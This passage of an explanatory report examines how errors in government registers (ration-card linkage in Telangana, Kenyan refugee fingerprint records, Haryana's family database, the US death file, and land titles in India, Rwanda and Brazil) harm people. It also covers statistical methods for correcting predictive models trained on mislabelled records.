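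### Telangana: another man's car

An identity number can establish who someone is, but not whether they are poor enough for a ration card. The southern Indian state of Telangana tries to determine this with Samagra Vedika, software that combines up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person. Since 2016, officials deciding on ration cards have had to consult it, though they can override it if they give reasons and evidence.

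Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation first published by Al Jazeera, describes how officials refused a ration card to the family of Bismillah Bee, a widow. Families that own a car are ineligible, and the software had matched her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. The entry in the vehicle register was correct, but the software had linked it to the wrong man.

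According to Amnesty International (2024), software of this kind usually starts linking records by discarding pairs that clearly belong to different people. It then scores each remaining pair on how similar the names, addresses and other details are, and groups two records into one profile if their score is above a chosen threshold.

Suppose 1,000 families apply for ration cards and 100 of them own a car. With a strict threshold, the software might find 85 of the owners and wrongly link a car to 5 of the 900 other families. A looser threshold might find 97 owners but wrongly link a car to 45 other families. The looser threshold saves the state the cost of 52 more ration cards, but 40 of the families denied those cards are eligible.

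Amnesty International worries that a state that has to justify the cost of the software will prefer a looser threshold. That is plausible, but nobody outside the project knows what threshold Telangana uses. Amnesty planned to test the commercial product behind Samagra Vedika with invented records, but gave up after a year, largely because access cost too much. The state had already refused to give journalists the source code, saying the company had rights over it.

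Telangana's government says that the software links a house or vehicle to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases. If "cases" means the links the software makes, fewer than one in twenty rejections is based on a wrong link. If it means all the families the software checks, the share of rejections that are wrong could be much higher. In the example, the looser setting gives a wrong link to only 4.5% of the 1,000 families, but 45 of its 142 rejections (32%) are wrong.

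In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered Telangana to make field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled, after a petitioner complained that cardholders had not had a hearing. Families submitted 491,899 applications. By July the state had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471 (7.5% of those processed).

The Pulitzer Center article concludes that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5% of the cards. This does not follow for all 1.9 million cancelled cards, because most of those households never applied. Some had presumably died out or moved away, and families who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply. Approved applications amount to 0.8% of all cancelled cards. Some of the mistakes may also not have come from the software, since Telangana had begun cancelling cards before it introduced Samagra Vedika.

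On the other hand, the approvals probably miss some mistakes. Bismillah Bee found the car's real owner, and officials accepted that the software had made an error. They then refused her again, saying the family's income was too high. The journalists found that this was also untrue, but her case would still count as a justified rejection.

Telangana was still using the software for new applications in January 2024, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). In 2025 the state issued more than 560,000 new cards, which South First's *No bribes, no brokers* describes as the end of an 11-year wait for thousands of families. Deccan Chronicle's *New Ration Cards Being Issued After 10 Years in TG* reported that officials were checking pending applications through detailed field surveys. Bismillah Bee shares a three-room house with 12 relatives, and a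 visitor could have seen that nobody there owned a car.

### Kenya: the right person, the wrong status

Fingerprints would probably have distinguished Syed Ali from Syed Hyder Ali, but they caused problems in Kenya. Privacy International's *When ID leaves you without identity* reports that tens of thousands of Kenyan citizens could not get national identity cards because their fingerprints were in refugee databases.

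Most of those affected are ethnic Somalis who grew up near the refugee camps in the country's north. During droughts, some parents registered their children as refugees to get food and medical care. Sahal Abdi Amin was eight when his uncle registered him at a camp in 2003. He left after four years, finished school and applied for an identity card as an adult. Officials refused his application because he was in the refugee database.

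The computer had matched the right person, so a more accurate scanner would not have helped him. The entry correctly recorded that someone had once registered him as a refugee, but he had Kenyan parents.

Without an identity card, a Kenyan cannot open a bank account, get a driving licence or claim government benefits, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). They also cannot register to vote. The government argued that families had caused the problem themselves and that it had to vet each person to keep foreigners from obtaining Kenyan papers. The argument for vetting is reasonable, since a real refugee could make the same claim as Amin.

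But vetting did not help those who passed it. According to the petition, committees had cleared 14,762 people in Garissa County and 4,952 in Wajir County, about half of the 40,000 people The Standard reports were affected. Amin had a clearance letter, but his name stayed in the refugee database and the registration office kept relying on that database. The government had therefore investigated nearly 20,000 people's entries and found them wrong, but never entered those findings in the system that made the decisions.

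In January 2025, a judge of the High Court of Kenya ruled in *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025) that a citizen by birth does not lose citizenship by registering as a refugee. He gave the authorities 60 days to remove from the database everyone they had already cleared. He would not declare the others citizens without vetting, but ordered the government to restart the process within six months. Privacy International reports that some people have received their cards, while thousands are still waiting.

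### Haryana: living pensioners recorded as dead

The north Indian state of Haryana keeps a database of families called Parivar Pehchan Patra, or PPP. Each family declares its members, income and other details, and the state checks these against other records. To estimate income, the state uses tax returns, government payrolls, crop sales and electricity consumption. Local committees of five people, including a student, also estimate what a family earns, and software combines their answers.

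The state uses the results to start and stop benefits. The table shows how many payments and cards it stopped and how many it later restored. The figures come from three 2023 replies to the state assembly, the Haryana Vidhan Sabha. Two are titled *Survey of Eligible Families*, and the third is titled *Response to Calling Attention Motion No. 23*.

| Benefit | Stopped | Restored after a recheck |
|---|---|---|
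| All pensions, 2022 to February 2023 | 104,655 | 67,614 (65%) |
| Old-age allowance only, up to August 2023 | 63,353 | 44,050 (70%) |
| Ration cards for poor families, December 2022 | 960,235 | 130,068 (14%) |

The first row makes the system look worse than it was in most of the state. Yamunanagar district alone accounted for 37,988 of the stopped pensions, and the state restored 90% of them, which suggests one large mistake rather than thousands of separate ones. In the other 21 districts, the state restored half of the pensions it had stopped, which is still a very high error rate for a decision that cuts off an old person's income. The 14% for ration cards is harder to interpret because the state rechecked only families who asked.

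Some people in Haryana lost their pensions because the database listed them as dead. The online form for registering a death has a field for the dead person's Aadhaar number, and the database then marks the holder of that number as dead. Some people entered their own number by mistake. A son who did this when reporting his father's death would be recorded as dead, while his father remained listed as alive. Between July 2021 and August 2023, the state received 7,583 requests to mark someone as alive again.

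One of the people whose pension stopped was a 102-year-old man named Chand. The Pulitzer Center reports that he went out in public with a placard that read, in the local dialect, "your uncle is alive". People can also lose a pension through the opposite mistake. Dhawan's *Errors in death-related records, several persons denied pension for months* reports that a 60-year-old woman lost the widow's pension she had received for ten years because official records listed her husband as living.

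By August 2023, 19,303 people were still without the old-age allowance. The government, citing the national register of deaths, told the assembly that 17,661 of them had been "conclusively proven to be dead". Most of them probably had died. But the register gets its information from the same online forms on which people had typed the wrong number. Unless staff also compared the names, the check would have confirmed that the son in the example was dead.

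The database has also helped people. Haryana uses it to find residents who qualify for the old-age allowance and offer it to them, and 103,828 people had received it this way by August 2023. The number of ration cards for poor families rose from 2.7 million in January 2022 to 3.7 million, despite the mass cancellation. About 10% of the people offered the allowance declined because the database had their details wrong. They could refuse a mistaken offer, but a pensioner wrongly recorded as dead goes without her payments until an official accepts that she is alive.

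Such cases have continued. The Tribune later reported that a man named Singh lost his pension after his wife died and the database listed them both as dead. An official blamed outdated Aadhaar details. The state is still expanding the system. Haryana Space Applications Centre's *Geo-Enabled System for Parivar Pehchan Patra (PPP)* (2026) presents a version that adds map locations to what it calls a single verified database of families.

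### The American death file

The United States has much better figures on false deaths. The Social Security Administration, which pays public pensions, records deaths in its master file and shares the records with other agencies and companies, including employers, financial firms and credit reporting agencies, according to PBS. A false entry can therefore stop someone's pension, close their bank account, block a loan, delay a tax refund and make it hard to get a job.

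*Beneficiaries Incorrectly Recorded as Deceased* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2026) reports that the Social Security Administration recorded 5.6 million deaths in 2025 and later found that 12,504 of those people were alive. That is 0.22% of the entries, far below the error rates in Haryana. About one in 26,000 of some 330 million living Americans was wrongly recorded as dead that year. The true number is somewhat higher, because the agency can count only the mistakes it has found.

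The 0.22% is also probably lower than the usual error rate for new deaths. Only about three million Americans die each year, so the 5.6 million must include many older deaths. Many of those probably come from the Social Security Administration's recent clean-up, and if they concern people born in the nineteenth century, few will turn up alive. If all 12,504 errors concerned people reported as having just died, the rate for new deaths would be about 0.4%.

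The number of false deaths has not clearly fallen over the past decade. The Blaze's *Dead or alive?* (2015) quotes the agency's then inspector general telling the Senate that there were fewer than 1,000 a month. The 2025 figure averages 1,042 a month. The agency says it has since tightened controls on manual data entry, which should help with one of the two main causes, staff typing the wrong Social Security number. The other is false reports from outside, by relatives, banks or other agencies, for example.

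Staff often do not record the causes, so it is hard to say more about them. The SSA Office of the Inspector General identified 24,219 people on benefits whom the agency had wrongly recorded as dead at least once between 2020 and 2024, and checked a random sample of 175. In 78 cases, staff had corrected the death without properly documenting why it had been recorded or removed. In two others, they had removed the death but had not restarted the person's benefits as required. Two in 175 would mean nearly 280 of the 24,219 people did not have their benefits restarted as required, but the sample is too small to give more than a rough estimate.

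The agency could record fewer living people as dead by rejecting any report that looks doubtful, but it would then keep paying more people who have died. Its software already rejects reports that don't match the master file closely enough. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *State Death Report Discrepancies Led to $327M in Improper Payments* (2025) found that the agency rejected more than 1.4 million state reports for this reason over four years, about one in ten.

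Those rejections led to US$327 million in improper payments, so there is good reason to review them. But accepting them all automatically could be worse. If 1% of the 1.4 million had carried a living person's number, the agency would have declared another 14,000 people dead. Staff would need to confirm the doubtful reports before stopping anyone's pension, and some payments to the dead would continue in the meantime.

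## What do land titles show?

Land registers often still list dead people as owners because their heirs never applied to change the name. Whether the heirs can lose the land as a result depends on how much legal weight the register has.

### Deeds and titles

Under deed registration, a public office keeps copies of sale deeds and mortgages but does not decide who owns the land. A careful buyer has to read the earlier deeds to check that each seller had the right to sell. Under title registration, officials examine the documents, name an owner for each plot, and change the name after each sale. Robert Torrens introduced a well-known version in South Australia in 1858, and many other places copied it.

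A title can be presumptive or conclusive. A presumptive title is evidence that the named person owns the land, and a court will accept it until someone proves otherwise. A conclusive title settles who owns the land because the state guarantees it. Deed registration can give only presumptive titles, while title registration usually aims to give conclusive ones.

India's land records create only a presumption of ownership, as Carnegie Endowment (2019) explains. One office registers the deed when somebody sells a plot. The revenue department separately keeps a "record of rights", which lists who holds each plot and grew out of land tax collection. IIHS (2017) quotes a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that an entry in these revenue records "does not confer title". The central government hopes to guarantee titles eventually. According to PRS's *Land records and titles India*, registered titles would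 first have to replace sale deeds as the main evidence of ownership, and the records would have to be clear and up to date.

### When a mistake becomes the law

If a forger sells somebody's house under a deed system, the owner keeps the house and the buyer loses the money they paid. Conclusive titles, like those in England's land register, are usually constitutive records, so an innocent buyer can become the owner even if the seller was a forger. A bank or tax office that consults the register will then correctly identify the legal owner, even though the previous owner never agreed to sell.

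In 2021, Mike Hall, a clergyman, returned to his house in Luton, north of London, and found a builder at work in it. Someone had used his identity to sell the house. The BBC reported that the police at first called the sale a civil matter because the Land Registry already listed the buyer as the owner.

English law allows the Land Registry or a court to change the register back, but makes this harder if the new owner occupies the property and did nothing careless or dishonest. Whoever ends up without the house can normally claim compensation from the registry. Suppose the house was worth £200,000 when the registry made the mistake and £320,000 when the dispute ended. If the original owner gets the house back, the new owner can claim up to £320,000. If the new owner keeps it, the original owner can claim only up to £200,000 plus interest, because in that case the law values the loss at the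 date of the mistake.

Systems of conclusive title usually deal with errors through compensation funds, which registries often pay for out of their fees. These funds suit a landlord who has lost one of several flats better than a family that has lost its only farm. The owner also has to discover the mistake and make a claim. The Carnegie Endowment discusses title insurance as an alternative. A private insurer pays the buyer if the seller turns out not to have owned the land. The courts still decide who owns it, so the real owner can keep it.

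### A plot registered to a dead father

In a hypothetical case, a widower named Ramaiah owned three acres in the southern Indian state of Telangana. He died in 2019 without a will, and his children Lakshmi, Suresh and Anil inherited equal shares. Each farms one acre. None of them applied to change the record of rights, which still lists Ramaiah as the only owner.

Telangana pays landowners a fixed sum per acre before each of the two main growing seasons. At the rate the state set in January 2025, ₹6,000 an acre, the payment for the plot is ₹18,000 a season. If the payment system has no record of Ramaiah's death, it sends the whole sum to his bank account, where whichever child has the card can withdraw it. If the system receives a record of the death from another database, it stops the payment and three working farmers get nothing. The state also insures the lives of registered owners of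 working age for ₹500,000. If Suresh died, his family could not claim because he was never registered as an owner.

Lakshmi then applies for a loan to buy seed and offers her acre as security. The bank searches the register for her name, finds no land, and turns her down. The check would be incomplete even if her name were there. *Study on Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* (2025), by the Indian economic research institute NCAER, found that registers in four northern states and territories generally recorded mortgages but not civil court cases or planning restrictions. If Anil were suing Lakshmi over the land, the bank probably wouldn't learn about it from the register.

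Finally the three decide to sell to a neighbour. The registration office needs the consent of the registered owner, Ramaiah, who is dead. The three can update the record first, which takes time and paperwork, or they can take the neighbour's money and sign a private agreement. If they choose the agreement, the neighbour will farm land still registered to Ramaiah and will face the same problems with payments and loans.

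Worse, Anil might tell officials that he is an only child, get himself registered as sole owner, and sell all three acres to a stranger. Under presumptive title, Lakshmi and Suresh can go to court, which should leave the stranger with at most Anil's acre, because Anil could not sell what he did not own. Under conclusive title, the stranger may keep all three acres, and Lakshmi and Suresh would have to claim the value of their two acres from a compensation fund.

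### How often Indian registers are out of date

India has almost finished computerising its land records. By January 2026, it had computerised 99.81% of its records of rights and 97.42% of its maps, and had linked the two in 84.32% of villages, according to *Implementation of Digital India Land Records Modernization Programme (DILRMP)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj. Banks, insurers and government departments use these records to check who owns land. Officials told the committee that computerising a record without a new survey may perpetuate old mistakes.

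The Administrative Staff College of India's *Quality of Land Records* (2024) compared the register with actual conditions in ten villages. The table gives the results for eight of them.

| Place | Ownership records out of date | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two villages in Chhattisgarh | 37% and 11% | The recorded owner had died |
| One village in Andhra Pradesh | 17% | Deaths, in about half of the cases |
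| Peruvanthanam, Kerala | 4% | The recorded owner had died |
| Kollengode, Kerala | 2% | The recorded owner had died |
| Nelliyampathy, Kerala | 80% | Registered sales that never reached the record |
| Two villages in Lakshadweep | 96% and 100% | Deaths and sales |

The samples were small, and the percentages in Peruvanthanam and Kollengode amount to roughly one landowner each. But the difference between 2% and 80% within one state is too large to be due to chance. In Nelliyampathy, nobody has clearly marked the boundary between private land and state forest, so officials require a certificate from the forest department before they will transfer a plot. Families bought land there, registered the deed, and still could not get their names into the ownership record.

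NCAER's survey of 1,342 landowners in eight villages in Punjab, Rajasthan, Delhi and Chandigarh was more reassuring. Most thought their land record was right, and errors appeared to affect only 2% to 3%. Asking owners whether they are satisfied is a weaker test than comparing entries with independent evidence, but *Do digitised land records mirror reality* (2018), a field study in Maharashtra, also found that owners' names were largely accurate. Wrong names are evidently rare in some Indian villages and normal in others, so a national average would be a poor guide to whether any one farmer's record is right.

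Even a small error rate would make a state guarantee expensive. Suppose the average plot is worth ₹1,000,000 and each title that names the wrong person leads to a claim for the full value. The guarantee then costs ₹100 per plot if one title in 10,000 is wrong, and ₹20,000 per plot if one in 50 is wrong.

Sales are becoming less of a problem because, in 17 Indian states, registering one automatically starts a request to change the ownership record. Officials must still notify people and hear objections where state law requires it. Andhra Pradesh changes the name on the record as soon as the registrar approves the sale. The Administrative Staff College of India praises the speed of this process but warns that it removes a check by revenue officials. The main remaining protection for public land is a list of plots that registrars must not transfer, but the software will allow the sale of any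 public plot missing from the list.

A death does not start the same process, so heirs normally have to apply, and those who already farm the land without dispute have little reason to. If 2% of owners die each year and their heirs take ten years on average to update the record, a fifth of all entries will name a dead person even if every sale is recorded immediately. The Standing Committee on Rural Development and Panchayati Raj wants every state to link sales to ownership records and argues that this creates "a single real-time source of truth for property ownership". The link would help buyers, but it would not update the record for heirs such as Ramaiah's children.

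### Telangana: more acres than land

Telangana began paying landowners in 2018 through a scheme called Rythu Bandhu, as Uday, Zaveri and Thomas report in *Linking welfare distribution to land records* (2020). To run the scheme, the state first updated its land records, and in 2020 it moved them to an online portal called Dharani.

Deccan Chronicle's *8-lakh acre gap found in land record, Dharani* reported in February 2025 that Dharani, the state's land records portal, listed 3.28 million acres in certain districts where the old paper register listed only 2.70 million. Officials had loaded the data without field checks, relying mainly on surveys from the 1930s, and had split plots into subdivisions that added up to more than the original plot. They had already removed another 200,000 excess acres from the portal.

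The state paid some people for this non-existent land. The newspaper puts the total loss since 2014 at thousands of crores of rupees (a crore is ten million), including farmers' life insurance and crop loan waivers, but does not explain how it got the figure. For most of the scheme's life, the seasonal payments were ₹5,000 an acre twice a year. Paying for all 582,000 surplus acres at that rate would cost about ₹5.8 billion a year, which is an upper limit on the loss from those payments.

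*Agri Land Re-Survey Exposes Huge Discrepancies In Land Records* (Reddy, 2026) explains one way the surplus arises. When part of a plot changes hands, officials often add an entry for the buyer without reducing the seller's. Suppose a man with five acres sells two. The register then shows five acres for him and two for the buyer, and the state pays ₹42,000 a season instead of ₹30,000. This can happen without fraud or any error in the payment software's arithmetic.

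A correction can make the total acreage right and still leave the wrong owners on record. Reducing the seller's entry by two acres would bring the plot back to five. Deleting the buyer's two acres would do the same, but it would take the land away from the person who had paid for it. An official who compares only the acreage with the old register cannot tell the two corrections apart.

In 2025 a new government replaced Dharani with the Bhu Bharati portal. Reddy reports that the law behind the new portal, like its predecessor, provided no effective way to resolve all these discrepancies. Andhrajyothy's *ధరణి అక్రమాలు భూభారతిలోనూ కొనసాగింపు?* (2026) adds that police are investigating suspected tampering with records in Dharani and suspected attempts to do the same in Bhu Bharati.

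Telangana has now decided to resurvey its land. Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana to survey farm land after 96 years* reports that the number of separately numbered plots has grown from about 4 million in 1948 to 22.9 million. The state has trained and licensed 5,520 surveyors for the work, according to *Telangana to launch statewide land re-survey in 2,240 villages*. *In Salaarnagar, a slow undoing of Dharani errors under Bhu Bharati* describes surveyors in one pilot village flying drones and consulting a village map from the 1950s, while some residents dispute the measurements. A new survey can establish that a plot has five acres instead of seven, but it cannot show who inherited the plot.

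Even a perfect land register would leave out many farmers, because it records who owns the land and not who farms it. Citizen Matters' *Updating land records in Telangana* estimates that the state has 1.4 million tenant farmers, and neither the record update nor Rythu Bandhu covered them. Rythu Bandhu's money for seed and fertiliser goes to the landlord, even one who lives in the city, rather than to the tenant who buys these supplies.

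### Rwanda: a new register that people stopped updating

Rwanda had the advantage of starting afresh. Between 2009 and 2013 the government registered more than ten million plots. Neighbours pointed out their boundaries together on aerial photographs. Few countries have mapped their land so quickly or cheaply.

Keeping the register up to date was harder. The World Bank economists Daniel Ali, Klaus Deininger and Marguerite Duponchel found that owners registered sales of 5.6% of residential plots in the capital, Kigali, in 2014/15, but only 0.1% of farm plots elsewhere. Farmland is probably sold less often than city housing, but household surveys showed that many rural families were also buying and selling land without telling the registry. One reason was a flat fee, which could be a large share of the price of a small field.

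Suppose 1% of farm plots change hands each year and owners register only a tenth of those sales. Each year, the register becomes wrong about who owns another nine plots in every thousand, and after ten years close to 9% of its entries are out of date. The errors will be most common on the cheapest plots, because a fixed registration fee deters their owners most.

The first registration also missed some owners. In the pilot areas, legally married women became more likely to have a recorded claim to the family's land, while women without a marriage certificate became less likely to have one.

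### Brazil: boundaries that owners draw themselves

Brazil's rural environmental registry, known as CAR, started from landholders' declarations rather than surveys. Under the Forest Code of 2012, anyone who holds rural land must mark its boundaries on a digital map, along with the forest the law requires them to keep. Officials are supposed to check each declaration, but most wait for years.

Under Brazilian law, an entry in CAR, the country's rural environmental registry, is not proof of ownership. But banks require one before they lend to farmers, and people who occupy public land illegally can use an entry to make their claim look official. Claudia Azevedo-Ramos and colleagues found that by the end of 2018 people had declared 11.6 million hectares of public forest in the Amazon as private property. That was 23% of the forest that the government had not yet assigned to any use, such as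 a park or an indigenous territory.

The registry treats such a claim as provisional, so the harm depends on what other institutions do with it. A bank will accept a land-grabber's declaration if it checks only that the farm has an entry, but it can reject the declaration by comparing the boundaries with a map of public forest. Since January 2024 Brazilian rules have required this comparison for rural credit, subsidised or not, with some exceptions. Even false declarations are useful, because they show the authorities who is claiming which piece of forest.

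### What titling has achieved

Despite these problems, formal land rights often encourage people to invest. In Rwanda's pilot areas, families did much more to protect their soil than similar families just outside, and the effect was strongest in households headed by women. In a randomised trial in Benin, Markus Goldstein and colleagues found that marking out and recording plots led farmers to make more long-term investments, such as planting trees, although their harvests had not yet improved.

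The evidence on credit is weaker. In a poor district of Buenos Aires, some squatters got titles and their neighbours did not, because some of the original landowners accepted the government's compensation and others fought it in court. Sebastián Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that families with titles improved their houses and kept their children in school longer, but got only slightly more credit. Klaus Deininger and Aparajita Goyal found that computerising the land registry in Andhra Pradesh increased lending in towns but had no measurable effect in the countryside. Lenders care about a borrower's income as well as collateral, and a small field is hard to sell if the borrower defaults.

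India has been extending titles to village houses, which older surveys mostly left out. *Unlocking property rights through SVAMITVA* (Ghosh and Sinha, 2026) describes a national programme that maps these houses by drone and issues legally recognised ownership cards, partly to help families borrow.

Governments also expect better records to reduce lawsuits. NCAER cites an estimate that 66% of civil cases in India concern land or property. It also cites research from Delhi in which only about 14% of property cases involved property records. If both figures applied across the country, faulty records would account for about 9% of civil cases. People would still fight over wills and unpaid rent, even with better records, and a better register might start some disputes by revealing old disagreements.

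### What is automated

Most of the automation in these registers uses fixed rules and database searches. Indian software sends sale details from one office to another, calculates payments per acre, and shows banks who owns a plot. India has also given more than 370 million plots an identification number based on their coordinates, so that different databases can refer to the same piece of land. Machine learning has a minor role, such as translating records between Indian languages. The land department's plans for 2026 to 2031 list artificial intelligence among the technologies it would like to introduce.

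Brazil has automated part of its boundary checking. Since 2021, federal software has been able to compare a declared farm with reference maps of rivers and vegetation and offer the owner a corrected version to accept. The maps serve as ground truth, so a misplaced stream on one map can produce wrong corrections on many farms at once.

In 2024, researchers from Stanford and Princeton trained a language model to search 5.2 million property records in Santa Clara County, California, for clauses that had barred people from living in a house because of their race. It found about 7,500. People had labelled the training examples by reading the pages, so the model learned to recognise these clauses and did not have to determine who owned a property. Lawyers could check each result against the page.

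Few systems appear to use land titles as labels, so almost everything that goes wrong for Ramaiah's children would happen without a trained model. The software looks up a name and applies a rule. Their case is therefore closer to Robodebt than to Rotterdam's fraud model, and the arithmetic of wrong labels does not apply to it.

Software that draws field boundaries from satellite images comes closest to being an exception. Sherrie Wang, François Waldner and David Lobell trained such a model on fields in France, where farmers declare their boundaries to claim subsidies, and then adapted it to India with a smaller set of hand-drawn examples. Such models are useful for estimating harvests, but the fields they find may not match the plots people hold title to. On Ramaiah's land, the model would probably find three fields, one for each child, where the register has a single plot. A model trained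 on the register's boundaries would learn to draw that single plot instead.

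## Can a model be corrected for errors in its records?

Developers can correct a model for errors in its records without fixing the records themselves, if they know how often the records are wrong. Those error rates are expensive to measure, and for some entries nobody can measure them.

### Reversing the errors

The recorded rate of fraud, q, depends on the true rate, p, and on the false-entry and missed-entry rates, α and β. Solving that formula for p gives

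p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

Among the recent movers in the earlier example, the records showed fraud in 8.75% of requests, α was 5% and β was 20%. The correction gives (0.0875 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.05, which is the true rate of 5%.

Developers can also build the correction into training by changing the loss, as Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) explain in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*. With the movers' error rates, each request labelled "fraud" counts as 1.27 frauds minus 0.27 honest requests, and each request labelled "honest" counts as 1.07 honest requests minus 0.07 frauds. The 875 fraud labels and 9,125 honest labels then add up to the correct totals of 500 frauds and 9,500 honest requests.

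Both versions depend on accurate error rates. The table shows the estimate for movers when α is the only value developers get wrong.

| Assumed α | Estimated fraud rate among movers |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.8% |
| 3% | 7.5% |
| 5% (correct) | 5.0% |
| 7% | 2.4% |
| 9% | Below zero |

A mistake about β matters less. Assuming 30% instead of 20% gives an estimate of 5.8%.

A department could easily make the mistake of using an α of 3% for everyone, because that is the average for movers (5%) and settled claimants (1%) if the two groups are the same size. It would then estimate fraud at 7.5% among movers and 2.5% among settled claimants, although the true rates are equal. The correction would make movers look three times as risky as settled claimants, up from 1.8 times in the uncorrected records.

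### What an audit costs

To measure α, auditors have to establish the truth about a random sample of cases and see how many honest people the records list as fraudulent. The number of honest cases they need, for a margin of error d at the usual 95% confidence, is about

n = 1.96² × α(1 − α) / d²

Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 honest cases. Auditors don't know in advance who is honest, so if 5% of requests are fraudulent, they have to check about 1,600 requests. They also need a separate sample for each group whose error rate might differ. Among movers, whose α is 5%, the same margin takes about 7,300 honest cases.

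Even then, the result is rough. For settled claimants, an error of half a point in α moves the estimated fraud rate from 5% to 4.4% or 5.6%. The 1,600 cases would include only about 80 frauds, so the audit could estimate a β of 20% only to within about nine points, which adds a similar amount of uncertainty. The audit would also estimate the fraud rate directly, to within about one point, without the formula. The formula is more useful if a department can apply one audit to several years of records, but that requires officials' error rates to stay the same.

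The sample has to be random. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which concerns online content that breaks a platform's rules, warns that error rates from a convenience sample can distort the correction. A benefits department that audited only appealed refusals would probably overestimate α, because wrongly accused people have more reason to appeal.

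The inputs can be wrong too. If Denise's file still had her old address, the model would treat her as a settled claimant and apply the wrong correction. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) notes that most research deals with errors in either the outcome or the inputs, but not both. It cites audits that found error rates as high as 56% for key variables in routine data on people with HIV.

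A small number of good checks can be more useful when combined with a large number of biased records. New Yorkers filed 9.6 million complaints about problems such as rats and damaged streets between 2021 and 2023, but residents of richer neighbourhoods complained more under the same conditions. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these complaints and about a million city inspections, leaving out inspections that a complaint had prompted. Its predictions correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' ratings as those of a model trained on complaints alone. The inspections covered only five of the 139 types of problem, so predictions for the other types could not be checked against them.

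A benefits agency could combine random checks with its ordinary case files in the same way. It would have to keep the random checks separate from checks prompted by suspicion, as the New York researchers did.

### Combining several imperfect measures

When no single measure is good enough to serve as the truth in an audit, a latent-variable model can treat the truth as unobserved and use several records as imperfect measures of it. Hyslop and Townsend took a similar approach with two sources on employment.

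Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, applied this idea to the health-care models that use medical costs as a stand-in for need. Their data, modelled on real patients' records, contained eight measures of health, including costs, blood pressure, cholesterol and the number of active chronic conditions. The model assumes that these measures are independent once a patient's true health is known:

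P(Y₁, Y₂ | Y*) = P(Y₁ | Y*) × P(Y₂ | Y*)

Here Y* is true health, and Y₁ and Y₂ are any two of the measures.

The researchers adjusted a cost-based risk score for race. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, and the gap was only slightly smaller. When the researchers predicted the latent measure of health instead, most of the gap disappeared. They also estimated that care for white patients cost about 22% more than care for equally healthy Black patients.

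This test was lenient because the number of chronic conditions was one of the model's eight measures. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have both low costs and few diagnoses.

Statisticians have used a related method to work out who has left Sweden. People who emigrate are supposed to tell the tax agency, but many don't, so they stay on the population register. Brown, Matechou and colleagues (2026), in *A capture-recapture hidden Markov model framework for register-based inference of population size*, followed 721,854 adults born abroad who first entered Sweden between 2003 and 2016. The researchers used ten registers of events and activities, such as work, study and having a child, to estimate whether each person was in the country each year.

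Some of these traces are misleading. A man who has moved abroad still appears in the family income register if his wife works in Sweden. For people who appeared only in that register, the model estimated the chance of being in Sweden at 70% for women and 61% for men in the first such year, and near zero for both by the third. A version of the model that did not account for misleading traces gave estimates about 3% to 4% lower for the share of registered people who had left.

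The method suits population estimates better than decisions about individuals. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their registers may miss homemakers. A woman who has lived in Malmö on her husband's income for three years could look like someone who has moved abroad, and an agency that used the method to remove people from the register might well remove her.

Adding more registers doesn't help if they all contain the same mistake. Germany plans to compare addresses across registers for its 2031 census, and its statistics office expects about 10 million cases to need clarification. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026) argues that most errors are probably deliberate, as when students stay registered at their parents' address. If a student gives that address to every agency, the comparison will find no conflict.

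A good fit also doesn't prove that the hidden variable is what researchers think it is. In *On estimating the size of overcoverage with the latent class model*, van der Heijden (2020) questions a model that splits the people on several registers into two hidden groups, one of which researchers interpret as people who should not be on the registers. The two groups might instead be people who deal with many agencies and people who deal with few.

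A measurement from outside the recording process can also help. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using sensor readings to correct counties' reports of disaster losses, since the readings don't depend on how thoroughly officials record damage. An equivalent is harder to find for child neglect or benefit fraud, where almost every measure depends on somebody noticing and reporting the problem.

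### Adding outside knowledge

A hierarchical Bayesian model has one layer for the true outcome and another for how it gets recorded. Developers enter what they know about the recording process as a range of plausible values, and the predictions reflect the remaining uncertainty.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, tested this approach on diabetes in the United States. Earlier research had estimated that 29% of uninsured people with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If 10% of each group had the disease, 7.1% of uninsured people and 8.4% of insured people would have a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses would therefore rate the uninsured as healthier.

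In the researchers' model, each person has a hidden level of severity, and a doctor diagnoses diabetes only above a threshold that is higher for people without insurance. The researchers could not infer these thresholds from diagnoses alone, so they set them using the earlier estimates. Their data also included blood sugar measurements, which let them check the predictions against the disease itself. The corrected predictions were close to the true rates in both groups, while ordinary models underestimated the risk.

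This is good evidence that the method works when somebody has already measured the errors. The same researchers also simulated crime and arrests. When they gave their model ranges centred on the correct values, it predicted offending about as well as a model trained on the simulated offences. When they entered wrong values, the predictions became less accurate and could be systematically wrong for heavily policed neighbourhoods.

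### When the decision changes the outcome

As in the earlier example of troubled families, an agency's help can lower the level of risk in its records, and a model trained on those records learns the lower level. In real child-welfare data that Zhang and Coston analyzed, a quarter of reports were followed by another report within six months. They estimate that the rate would have been about 30% if the agency had screened out every report, and about 20% if it had screened in every one.

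Decisions can also change the error rates. Guerdan and colleagues looked again at medical costs as a stand-in for need and found that α was 64% and β was 13% among patients in a programme of extra care, compared with 37% and 39% among other patients. One pair of error rates would therefore be wrong for both groups. The difference makes sense if closer supervision leads to more treatment and therefore higher costs.

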